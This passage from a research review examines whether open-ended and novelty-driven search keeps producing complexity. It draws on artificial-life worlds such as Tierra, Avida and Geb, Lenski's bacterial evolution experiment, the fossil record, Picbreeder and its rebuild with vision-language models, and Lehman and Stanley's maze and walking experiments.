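### Do simple behaviours run out?

Some proponents expect the right kind of novelty to increase capability. According to Cao and Yang, Genewein and colleagues argue that if intelligence is a form of search, a suitable open-ended search will produce progressively stronger general performance. This leaves open what makes a search suitable.

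Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a search for novelty must eventually produce complexity, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. A two-legged robot that gets credit only for doing something new will first fall over in several different ways. Once it has used those up, it has to stay upright for a while, and eventually it has to walk. Their search also used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

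A search that keeps finding different behaviours must eventually find some that have no short description, because there are only 2^k − 1 strings of fewer than k bits. But the required length grows slowly, since a million different behaviours could all have descriptions of fewer than 20 bits. A longer description also doesn't imply greater ability, since a growing list of coin tosses gets harder to describe without becoming more capable of anything.

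The argument works for the robot because gravity and the robot's body limit the ways it can do something new. If there is an easier way to produce novelty, the search can follow that instead. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from a maze, robots could reach new places just by wandering around outside it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, though a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in only 2.

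Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* describes an even simpler example, a model by Arend Hintze. Each agent moves across a grid by following its genome, a list of left, right and forward instructions. It gets more reward for crossing squares that few others have crossed. The genomes' complexity, measured by their compressed size, grew exponentially, and separate runs diverged further from one another, but the agents still did nothing except trace paths.

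Taylor replies that the model allows only exploratory novelty, because its world has no physics that could give the movements new effects. That seems right, but it means the argument about complexity depends on the world being rich. Taylor also regards continuing innovation and the evolution of complex agents as separate research goals.

### Filters, taste and general skills

Another reply is to filter out useless candidates. Hughes and colleagues list four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution proposed by Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley. One is a minimal criterion that every individual must meet before it can reproduce. If robots must walk ten metres, the search can't fill up with robots that fall over. But it could keep finding new ways to walk ten metres forever, and if somebody keeps raising the required distance, distance becomes the objective.

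To avoid this, Soros and Stanley's second condition requires new individuals to create new ways to meet the criterion, as a new plant does when it provides food for animals. This could keep evolution going without anybody raising the standard. But the new opportunities need not demand more skill than the old ones, and animals that compete for them could cycle through the same strategies.

A language model could instead judge what is worth pursuing, because its training on human writing gives it some grasp of what people find interesting. The OMNI system already uses one to choose training tasks. Such a model would reject the coin tosses. It might also recognise whether an idea is new to humanity or only to the system, a distinction that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws.

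People are interested in many things that make nobody more capable, and a judge trained on past writing does not close the verifier gap. If people kept correcting the judge, they would supply some of the direction. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

The most promising reply is that general skills are useful in many situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents which train on diverse challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks. Suppose learning each task separately takes 10 units of computation, whereas a general skill takes 100 units to learn and then 2 per task. An agent that faces 13 or more tasks uses less computation by learning the general skill.

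A stream of new tasks favours general skills only if the tasks have enough in common and the same agent has to do many of them. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) acknowledges that an open-ended process might instead produce a large population of specialists, and proposes aiming the process at a single generalist. Keeping a large store of solutions is not enough to produce general skills either. Momennejad and Raileanu object that systems built on stepping stones tend to replay a whole skill when a similar situation comes up, without breaking it into parts that they could recombine in unfamiliar situations.

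*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the reply. The researchers used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. When each program had to beat only one opponent, the evolved programs together defeated or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but a typical one alone defeated only about 28%. The researchers then made each new program compete against all the previous winners, which also discourages cycling. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had not trained on, while programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

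The method has a built-in source of diminishing returns. As the list of past winners grows, each new one makes less difference to what the next program must do. If every opponent counts equally, the newest makes up a tenth of the challenge when there are ten opponents and a thousandth when there are a thousand.

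## Long runs of artificial worlds

Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have built small computer worlds, put self-copying programs or simulated creatures in them, and left them to run. Most of these worlds have no set objective, and whatever gets enough space, energy or processor time reproduces. If search can keep producing new things without direction, new kinds of programs or creatures should keep appearing in these worlds.

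### Tierra's parasites

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and it ran by these rules:

- Each program gets a slice of processor time in turn. It finds markers at its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there. The copy then runs as a separate program.
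- Once memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs. Old programs usually go first, and errors move a program up the queue.
- About one bit flips at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some copies differ from their parents.
- A program can write only in its own memory, but it can run its neighbours' code.

The last rule made parasites possible. In the original program, the marker 1100 labels the copying code, and 1110 marks the program's end. A single flipped bit turns the first marker into the second. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and makes a copy that lacks the copying code. This parasite cannot reproduce alone, but it can run the copying code of an intact program within a few hundred instructions. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

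The programs then evolved defences and new ways to exploit each other, none of which Ray had designed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions evaded them. Others became "hyper-parasites", which drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite ran their copying code, the code replaced the parasite's address and length with their own, so the parasite's processor copied them from then on. Later came programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and then cheats of 27 instructions that exploited this cooperation.

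Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, favoured neither short nor long programs. Program lengths stayed near 80 for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions. After that, the most common length kept changing, but Ray never saw the typical range move substantially higher or lower. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 different lengths, so variation continued. Ray studied the ecology closely only in worlds that favoured short programs, so he could have missed new strategies among the long ones. But Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth.

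### Avida's list of tasks

Avida, a later world built on the same idea, gives each program its own private memory and a place on a grid. It also adds an objective of sorts, because programs earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers.

In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine such operations. The hardest, EQU, which checks two numbers bit by bit for equality, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. Programs in the first group had reached the simpler operations because each one was rewarded, and those operations served as stepping stones to EQU.

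Avida's programs did become more capable, but people had written the list of operations that earned rewards. Once a program can perform all nine, it gets no reward for acquiring a tenth.

### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed "evolutionary activity statistics" so that researchers could measure whether an artificial world was still producing novelty instead of relying on impressions. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses these statistics to sort worlds into three classes.

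The researcher first chooses which components to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or species. Each component has a counter, its activity, which rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics come from these counters:

- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- *New activity* adds up only those counters that have just passed the level that luck could explain, and divides by the diversity. It stays positive if new components keep proving that they can last.

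The researcher runs a neutral "shadow" of the artificial world to measure how much activity chance alone could produce. Whenever a creature is born in the original world, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. Mutation rates are the same in both. Survival in the shadow doesn't depend on a creature's traits, so only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

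Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's world of creatures that fight, trade and mate, and to the fossil record:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | Echo with extreme mutation rates, and all its shadows |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
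| 3: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

They suspected that no existing artificial world belonged in class 3. A year earlier, Bedau and other colleagues had found no strong upward trend in Bugs, a world of simple agents, or in Evita, a world much like Tierra.

Under the formal definition, a statistic is "unbounded" only if it grows at least in proportion to time, so a world whose diversity grew forever, but only logarithmically, would count as bounded. But a component only has to last to count as a success. A new limb length and the first flying creature would each add one component, and the counts would not show which of them could do more.

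### Whether Geb passed

Alastair Channon's Geb is a world of creatures that turn, move, kill and reproduce. Each has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genes. *Passing the ALife test* reports 20 runs, and a typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. No more than 400 creatures could live at once, so diversity could not grow for long. But useful genes stayed in the population as new ones joined them, so mean activity kept rising. Channon therefore put Geb in an extended class 3 that allows for this pattern. No artificial world had reached that class before.

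Channon also raised the two main objections to this result. One is that a single gene that never dies out can make the mean grow forever. Suppose a population has 100 genes, and 99 of them keep being replaced and are about ten steps old, while one survives from the start. After a million steps the mean activity is about 10,000, although the typical gene still has an activity of about ten. The median avoids this problem, but Geb's median appeared bounded once Channon had allowed for the shadow. The other objection is that over a long run the shadow's genes drift so far from the real ones that it may no longer be a fair comparison.

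Channon's repair was to reset the shadow to a copy of the real world at regular intervals and to require growth in the median as well. Geb passed again, as Channon reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. When Stout and Spector tried to fool the improved test with random drift and with goals that changed on a schedule, they failed, according to Channon's later paper, *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. ("Tokyo type 1" is a workshop's name for the continuing production of interesting new kinds of things.)

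Others doubted that passing the test meant much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to meet the 1998 standard and found the successful ones so unimpressive that he concluded open-endedness had to involve something more. Channon disputed that they had met it, because one showed less new activity than its shadow and another had a lower mean. But Channon concedes that behaviour in Geb, the only self-contained artificial world to pass the improved test, soon becomes impractical to observe directly, so its later inventions are hard to describe.

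Subtracting the shadow can change the result. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a simulated world 20 times, for two million steps each, with creatures that eat one another. Judging the graphs by eye, they thought total activity was unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After they subtracted the shadow, no run looked unbounded, and new activity was almost always zero. They counted individual trait values, such as a speed of 3, and say that counting whole creatures or species might give a different result.

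### MODES and the four conditions

The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, works without a shadow. It ignores any component whose descendants die out within a set number of generations, and measures four properties of the set that remains: how much it has changed since the last check, how many of its members have never appeared before, the complexity of its most complex member, and its diversity. A world that cycled through rock, paper and scissors would score on change but not on novelty, a difference that a single activity total can hide.

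Because lineages can also pass the filter by luck, Channon argues that persistence alone cannot replace the comparison with a shadow. López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida. They also criticise activity statistics because the choice of components is arbitrary and the counters do not detect when an old component acquires a new function.

Soros and Stanley's four necessary conditions, the first two of which have already come up, concern what a world needs in order to keep inventing:

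1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Their possible size and complexity must have no limit in principle.

Chromaria is an artificial world built to test these conditions. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and each can settle and reproduce only in a place whose colours match its own closely enough. A settled creature becomes part of the landscape, so its colours give later creatures new places to settle. The first condition would fail if every creature could reproduce wherever it stopped, and the second would fail if settled creatures did not change the landscape.

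Soros and Stanley compared the full world with versions that each lacked one condition, and found that evolution was less inventive in the reduced versions. This is evidence that the conditions matter in Chromaria, but it cannot show that every possible world needs them or that a world with all four will never level off. Chromaria's creatures were also still solving one kind of problem, finding a matching colour.

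### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself, but in *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs. They used 131,072 of them, each 64 bytes long, in a variant of a very small programming language called Brainfuck. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves again. The joined program could overwrite itself as it ran. Nothing rewarded copying, but in 40% of 1,000 runs self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

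The researchers argued that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote one another. Replicators took over about as often without random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a hand-written replicator, so the replicators had not simply been present from the start.

Two years later, a group that included two of the same researchers weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, before it has spread. They counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before the first one:

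| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| Random programs, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 added to the favoured bytes | 94,000 |

The last method benefits from human knowledge. Each program is 64 bytes long, so a program can use the number 64 to find the start of its neighbour. With that small change to the sampling, blind guessing needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the interacting world did. Interaction still mattered afterwards, because a replicator cannot spread among programs that never meet.

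Evolution continued after some takeovers. In a version that simulated the Z80, a real processor, the first replicators copied themselves a little at a time and formed mixed communities. Replicators that used the processor's block-copy instructions later displaced them. In a version with one long shared memory, replicators stayed broadly similar, and the shortest ones hardly changed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their evidence of growing complexity after takeover as anecdotal.

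### Language models in Core War

Random mutation ruins most programs, so a better source of changes might keep a world producing new ones for longer. In the Core War experiment Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose the changes. Two programs of at most 100 instructions each fight in a memory of 8,000 cells for up to 80,000 steps. The researchers made 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program, and tested the winners against 317 human-written opponents that the search had not used.

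Over successive rounds, the winners did better against these opponents, and separate runs came to behave more alike. One evolved program beat 80% of the human-written programs outright. When each new program competed against as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles.

Behaviour also changed less with each round, although the code varied as much between runs as before. Here capability grew while behaviour became less novel, the opposite of the coin-tossing machine. Each new opponent counted for less as the rounds went on, which explains part of the slowdown but not why separate runs converged. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the game favours one general-purpose way of fighting. In early tests, larger language models did not do significantly better, which also suggests that the game limited progress.

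### Three explanations for a plateau

The first possible explanation is that the worlds have not levelled off and the measures miss what is new. This may be true in places, since activity statistics can miss a new function in an old gene, and a world can score well while its inventions remain obscure, as happened with Geb. But the same statistics do detect growth in the fossil record, and researchers watching artificial worlds directly have not found a long series of inventions that the statistics missed.

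Too little computation is a more plausible explanation. Ray's mainframes ran about a million Tierra instructions a minute, so the longest run would have taken about two days. One of the random-code experiments ran about as many instructions, three billion, every second, although the two kinds of instruction are not equivalent. Early researchers may have stopped too soon. Tierra's programs once stayed near their original length for 1.44 billion instructions before they changed abruptly, and anyone who had stopped that run after a billion would have reported a plateau.

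Faster computers help only if the world contains something that a run can feasibly reach. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation. No replicator appeared in billions of executions, though a hand-written one spread quickly when they planted it. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Random code would match 25 particular bytes about once in 10^60 attempts. Many different replicators may exist, which would improve the odds, but the contrast with Brainfuck shows how much the outcome depends on the designers' choice of language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the language in the random-code world stays fixed throughout a run.

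A limited world is therefore the best-supported explanation, although limited computation often contributes. In Tierra, a program can prosper only by copying itself or by exploiting another program's copying. Avida offers no further rewards once a program can do every task on its list. Changing the world can matter more than running it for longer. In Avida, the hardest operation began to evolve when the designers rewarded simpler ones.

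In 2019 Channon tested the two limits together by enlarging Geb's world to hold more creatures and allowing them larger neural networks. Raising either limit alone increased the complexity of the most complex creature only up to a ceiling. Raising both let complexity keep growing as far as the experiments went, but only logarithmically, so each equal step in complexity required doubling both the population and the maximum network size. A self-improving system that scaled the same way would never hit a ceiling, but after 20 such steps it would need about a million times its starting resources. Channon regards finding a world whose complexity grows faster as a grand challenge for the field.

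## Biological evolution and human-guided search as comparison cases

Biological evolution and human-guided search, two processes outside computer simulation, have kept producing new things without a shared goal. Life on Earth has done so for billions of years, and visitors to the Picbreeder website bred thousands of pictures, many recognisable as faces, animals or cars. Biologists have also watched bacteria evolve in a laboratory long enough to ask whether the bacteria's progress is levelling off.

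### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from two almost identical strains. Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of the culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold over roughly 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later. They froze the samples for generation 82,500 in November 2025, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025).

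Because frozen bacteria can be revived, an evolved population can compete against its own ancestor. The researchers mix the two in one flask and count each kind before and after they grow, telling them apart by a harmless genetic marker that makes one form red colonies and the other white. Fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the evolved bacteria double eight times while the ancestors double five times, the evolved population's fitness is 1.6.

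In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. In both formulas, w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

- *Hyperbolic curve:* w = 1 + 0.7007 t/(t + 4431). The fraction approaches 1 as t grows, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007.
- *Power law:* w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950. This curve has no ceiling.

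| Generation | Hyperbolic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

The power law fitted better than the hyperbolic curve. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both to only the early data, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, whereas the hyperbolic curve predicted too little improvement.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbolic curve 1.3%.

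The better-fitting curve, a power law, has no upper bound, but its growth slows drastically. Fitness rises by 37% in the first 5,000 generations and by only 0.8% between generations 55,000 and 60,000. It reaches 2 after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, and 4 after about 420 million generations, or 175,000 years. A self-improving program that followed this curve would keep improving indefinitely, but far too slowly to produce an intelligence explosion.

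No finite run can rule out a ceiling, and a bounded curve that approaches its limit more slowly than the hyperbolic one might fit the data just as well. Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely, "or at least for a long time".

*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) gives one clue to why progress slows. The researchers inserted DNA into genes throughout the genomes of ancestral bacteria and their descendants from generation 50,000, then measured the effects on fitness. Harmful insertions were about as common in the descendants as in the ancestors, but beneficial ones were much rarer.

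A population can also evolve in a way that limits its later improvement. One of the nine had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000, so it should have had the most room to improve, yet it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations had left fewer or smaller improvements available to it.

### What the competitions leave out

Fitness in these experiments measures how well a strain competes in a shared flask, not its general ability. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a strain can win there without growing faster than its ancestor when each grows alone. The evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately.

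The result of a competition can also depend on the proportions of the competitors. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) rebuilt five beneficial mutations from the early generations and found that their advantage varied with how common the mutants were. The method of calculating fitness matters too. When Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation, the long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point.

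The upward trend is probably real despite these problems. If the bacteria were evolving in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, some later strains would lose to much earlier ones. Lenski and a colleague had looked for such inconsistencies in hundreds of competitions between samples from one population, and found no significant ones.

A more serious omission is the experiment's clearest and most striking example of a new ability. The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food under these conditions. One population evolved the ability to eat it, but Lenski and colleagues had to exclude that population because the standard competition doesn't work for it. The two curves therefore describe bacteria getting better at their original way of life.

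The experiment counts against the idea that improvement always needs a changing environment. The researchers keep the food, temperature and routine as constant as they can, and fitness has still risen for tens of thousands of generations. But in the nine populations they tested, the gains were small and in one narrow skill, so the result doesn't undermine Clune's case for changing environments if the aim is broad intelligence.

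### Counting families of fossils

Bedau and colleagues applied their activity statistics, which count components that last, to two lists of fossil families (groups of related species, such as the cats). One list had 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and the other had 3,358 families of marine animals.

Both lists begin with the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Mass extinctions are clear in the data, but the number of families rose over the whole time span and new ones kept appearing. This is why the fossil record was placed in their unbounded class.

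This test was easier than the one for artificial worlds because Bedau and colleagues did not compare the fossils with a neutral shadow. They assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had already shown its adaptive value. This difference matters because in de Pinho and Sinapayen's simulated world, all the apparently unbounded growth disappeared once they subtracted the shadow.

Recent fossils are also more available to study than old ones, so diversity could seem to rise even if it had stayed constant. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it for future work.

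### Did anything push life towards complexity?

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than the first cells. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this increase does not require a general push towards complexity. Life began close to the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Most organisms stayed simple, and bacteria still thrive.

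In a simple model of passive spread, a million lineages start at the minimum complexity. At each step, every lineage becomes one unit more or less complex with equal probability, but none can fall below the minimum. After 10,000 steps, half the lineages are still within about 67 units of the minimum, while the most complex one is about 500 units above it. After 40,000 steps, the most complex one is about 1,000 units above it. The maximum keeps growing even though complexity gives no advantage, but each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

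By contrast, if a driven trend gave each step a 51% chance of going up and a 49% chance of going down, the average lineage would be more than 200 units above the minimum after 10,000 steps and more than 800 after 40,000. Hardly any lineages would remain near the minimum.

The biologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. One is to check whether the minimum complexity has risen. It clearly hasn't for life as a whole, but simple organisms might survive in their own niches even if selection favoured complexity elsewhere. A better test takes lineages already well above the minimum and checks whether complexity increases from ancestor to descendant more often than it decreases. McShea tried this with the backbones of mammals, measuring complexity by the differences between vertebrae, and found no general tendency to increase. This supports the passive account for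 one structure in one group of animals, but a push towards complexity could still exist in others.

If human brains arose through a passive spread in complexity, they would be equally good proof that undirected evolution can produce intelligence. But this process would be a less encouraging model for engineers, because most of the search would take place among simple organisms and increases in maximum complexity would take longer and longer.

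On either account, evolution proves only that some process of this kind can produce intelligence, not that a particular algorithm has the necessary ingredients. Tierra had mutation, selection and an arms race with parasites, yet its programs did not keep getting more complex. Earth differs from an artificial world in chemistry, size, the age of its life and much else, and nobody can rerun the history of life with one of these changed. Picbreeder is more useful in this respect because researchers can rebuild it and change one part at a time.

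### How visitors bred pictures

Picbreeder was a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor started with either random images or a picture that someone else had published. The site showed a set of variants, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the program produced new variants by random mutation. Visitors could publish results they liked, and others could then branch from them. Researchers have the ancestry of 9,758 published images. Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but the longest lasted 765.

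Picbreeder stored each picture as a small neural network rather than as pixels. The network took a point's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the point's colour and brightness. Making brightness depend on the sine of the distance from the centre produces rings, and using the sine of the horizontal coordinate instead produces vertical stripes. Changing one weight can widen all the stripes together, so a mutated picture often stays coherent. Picbreeder evolved the networks with NEAT, so they started small and grew.

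In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley tested whether evolution could rediscover images that visitors had bred. They set the images as targets and rewarded candidates for resembling them. The search rarely succeeded, even though visitors had already evolved the same images. Deception explains this well, since the alien face that led to Stanley's sports car would have scored badly for resemblance to a car.

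The experiment is strong evidence against using resemblance to a target as the only guide for evolution, but other methods can do better with the same targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that preserving a variety of candidates helps. Gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, reproduces the images well in a network with a fixed layout. However, someone has to discover a picture before it can be set as a target.

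A copy may also be a worse starting point for further discoveries. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued in 2025 that gradient descent produces networks with tangled internal structure. Changing a single weight in the network for a skull image that visitors had bred could open the mouth or make an eye wink. Similar changes to the copy made by gradient descent distorted the whole picture.

Picbreeder's success depended on more than variation and an archive. Its designers chose an encoding that favours smooth and symmetrical shapes, and visitors to the site judged every generation. They had no common goal, but they already knew what skulls and cars looked like.

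### Replacing the visitors with AI

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, in place of people. Their main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once the archive held at least 100 pictures, the model saw 100 of them at the start of each session. It chose one to branch from or started afresh. It then picked parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one result with a title. Other instances of the model rated the published pictures. The researchers ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

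Earle and colleagues describe the agents as having no explicit objective, but their instructions were to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This is still a goal, though much vaguer than a target picture, and not all visitors to the original website shared it.

The researchers compared the archives on four measures. *Object match* scores how well the closest picture matches each of 1,824 names of things. *Visual variety* measures how widely the pictures are spread, by picking 100 that are far apart and calculating how large circles around them must be to cover all the rest. *Caption variety* does the same with model-written descriptions of the pictures. *Tree balance* measures how evenly the family tree branches.

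| Who made the choices | Object match | Visual variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The basic version nearly matched people at producing recognisable objects, but its pictures were hardly more varied than those made by random choice. It kept branching from the same images, and its archives filled with dozens of near-copies. People also seem to have moved between less closely related subjects. One of their cars descended from a face, an eye and a frog, whereas a car bred by the model came from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

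Making a quarter of the selections at random increased variety without reducing object match. A model given one previous turn did better than a model with no memory, but with ten previous turns its object match fell to 0.079, about the same as random choice. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms.

Giving the model different personalities, such as a bored teenager or a lover of fractals, increased variety the most. With 1,000 personalities, the model roughly matched people on object match and caption variety. But 10% to 20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like optical illusions for the models, so some of the measured variety may exist only in the captions. The human archive still looked sharper and more diverse to the researchers,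 though they did not test this with independent human judges.

The fixed sessions may have held the models back, since some people continued for hundreds of generations. But when the researchers let the agents decide when to publish, the agents published almost identical pictures in quick succession. The runs were also too short to show whether discoveries would have continued. Producing an archive as large as the human one would cost about $10,000 if the agents kept full memory of each session.

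## Experiments that reward novelty instead of progress

People chose every picture on the original Picbreeder, so its archive cannot show how far a search would get without human taste. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley replaced human choice with a calculation in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their algorithm, novelty search, runs the usual evolutionary loop but scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, not by its progress toward the goal. Researchers can therefore run the same program on the same task and change only the scoring rule.

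### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the few numbers that record what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Copy the current candidates with random changes, and run each copy to get its descriptor.
2. Compare that descriptor with those of the current population and the archive, which holds earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
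3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from the k candidates most like it.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Keep the most novel candidates as parents and discard the rest.

The formula for the novelty of a candidate x is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x, and dist is the distance between two descriptors.

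Suppose k is 2, the archive threshold is 3, and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). Two new robots stop at (0, 1) and (4, 3). The one at (0, 1) is 1 and 2 units from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. The one at (4, 3) is 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3.5 and it enters the archive. If the goal is at (1, 1) behind a wall, a search that rewards closeness will rank the robot at (0, 1) higher because it is only 1 unit away, even though it is stuck, while novelty search will rank the robot at (4, 3) higher.

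A behaviour earns a lower novelty score once the search has produced a similar one. A robot that stopped at (4, 4) would have scored about 4.1 before this round, but now it scores only 2.5 because it has a neighbour 1 unit away.

### Two mazes and a walking robot

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal, and a neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. One version of the search rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, another for stopping somewhere new, and a third gave them random scores. All three used the NEAT algorithm with the same settings and had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots tested in each run. A robot succeeded if it stopped within five units of the goal.

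| Reward | Medium maze: runs solved | Robots tested, on average | Hard maze: runs solved | Robots tested, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness worked much better than random scores, though it took three times as long as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, where the route leads away from the goal for much longer, rewarding closeness did no better than random scores. Ignoring the goal was not enough to solve the hard maze, since random scores also ignore it and nearly always failed.

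The result does not depend on NEAT. According to Lehman and Stanley, Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, and searching for novelty alone again found solutions fastest. Combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

The other task was walking. A simulated two-legged robot had six joint movements to control and only two sensors, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell. The objective-based search rewarded distance from the start, while novelty search compared robots by their positions at each second. Over 50 runs each, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from the objective-based search travelled 2.88. The longest walk was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 for the objective-based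 search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait, whereas more than 40% of the objective-based runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

This comparison is less controlled than the maze comparison, because the novelty score used the robot's whole path and the distance score used only its end point. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective could not have used the path without favouring a particular style of walking. They also did not test random scores on this task. An average of four metres in 15 seconds is still poor walking, so the experiment is better evidence that distance is a deceptive reward than that novelty search is a good way to build walking robots.

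Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't reward refining a solution, so they suggest passing its best results to an ordinary objective-based search. Later methods reward both quality and novelty.

### Choosing what counts as different

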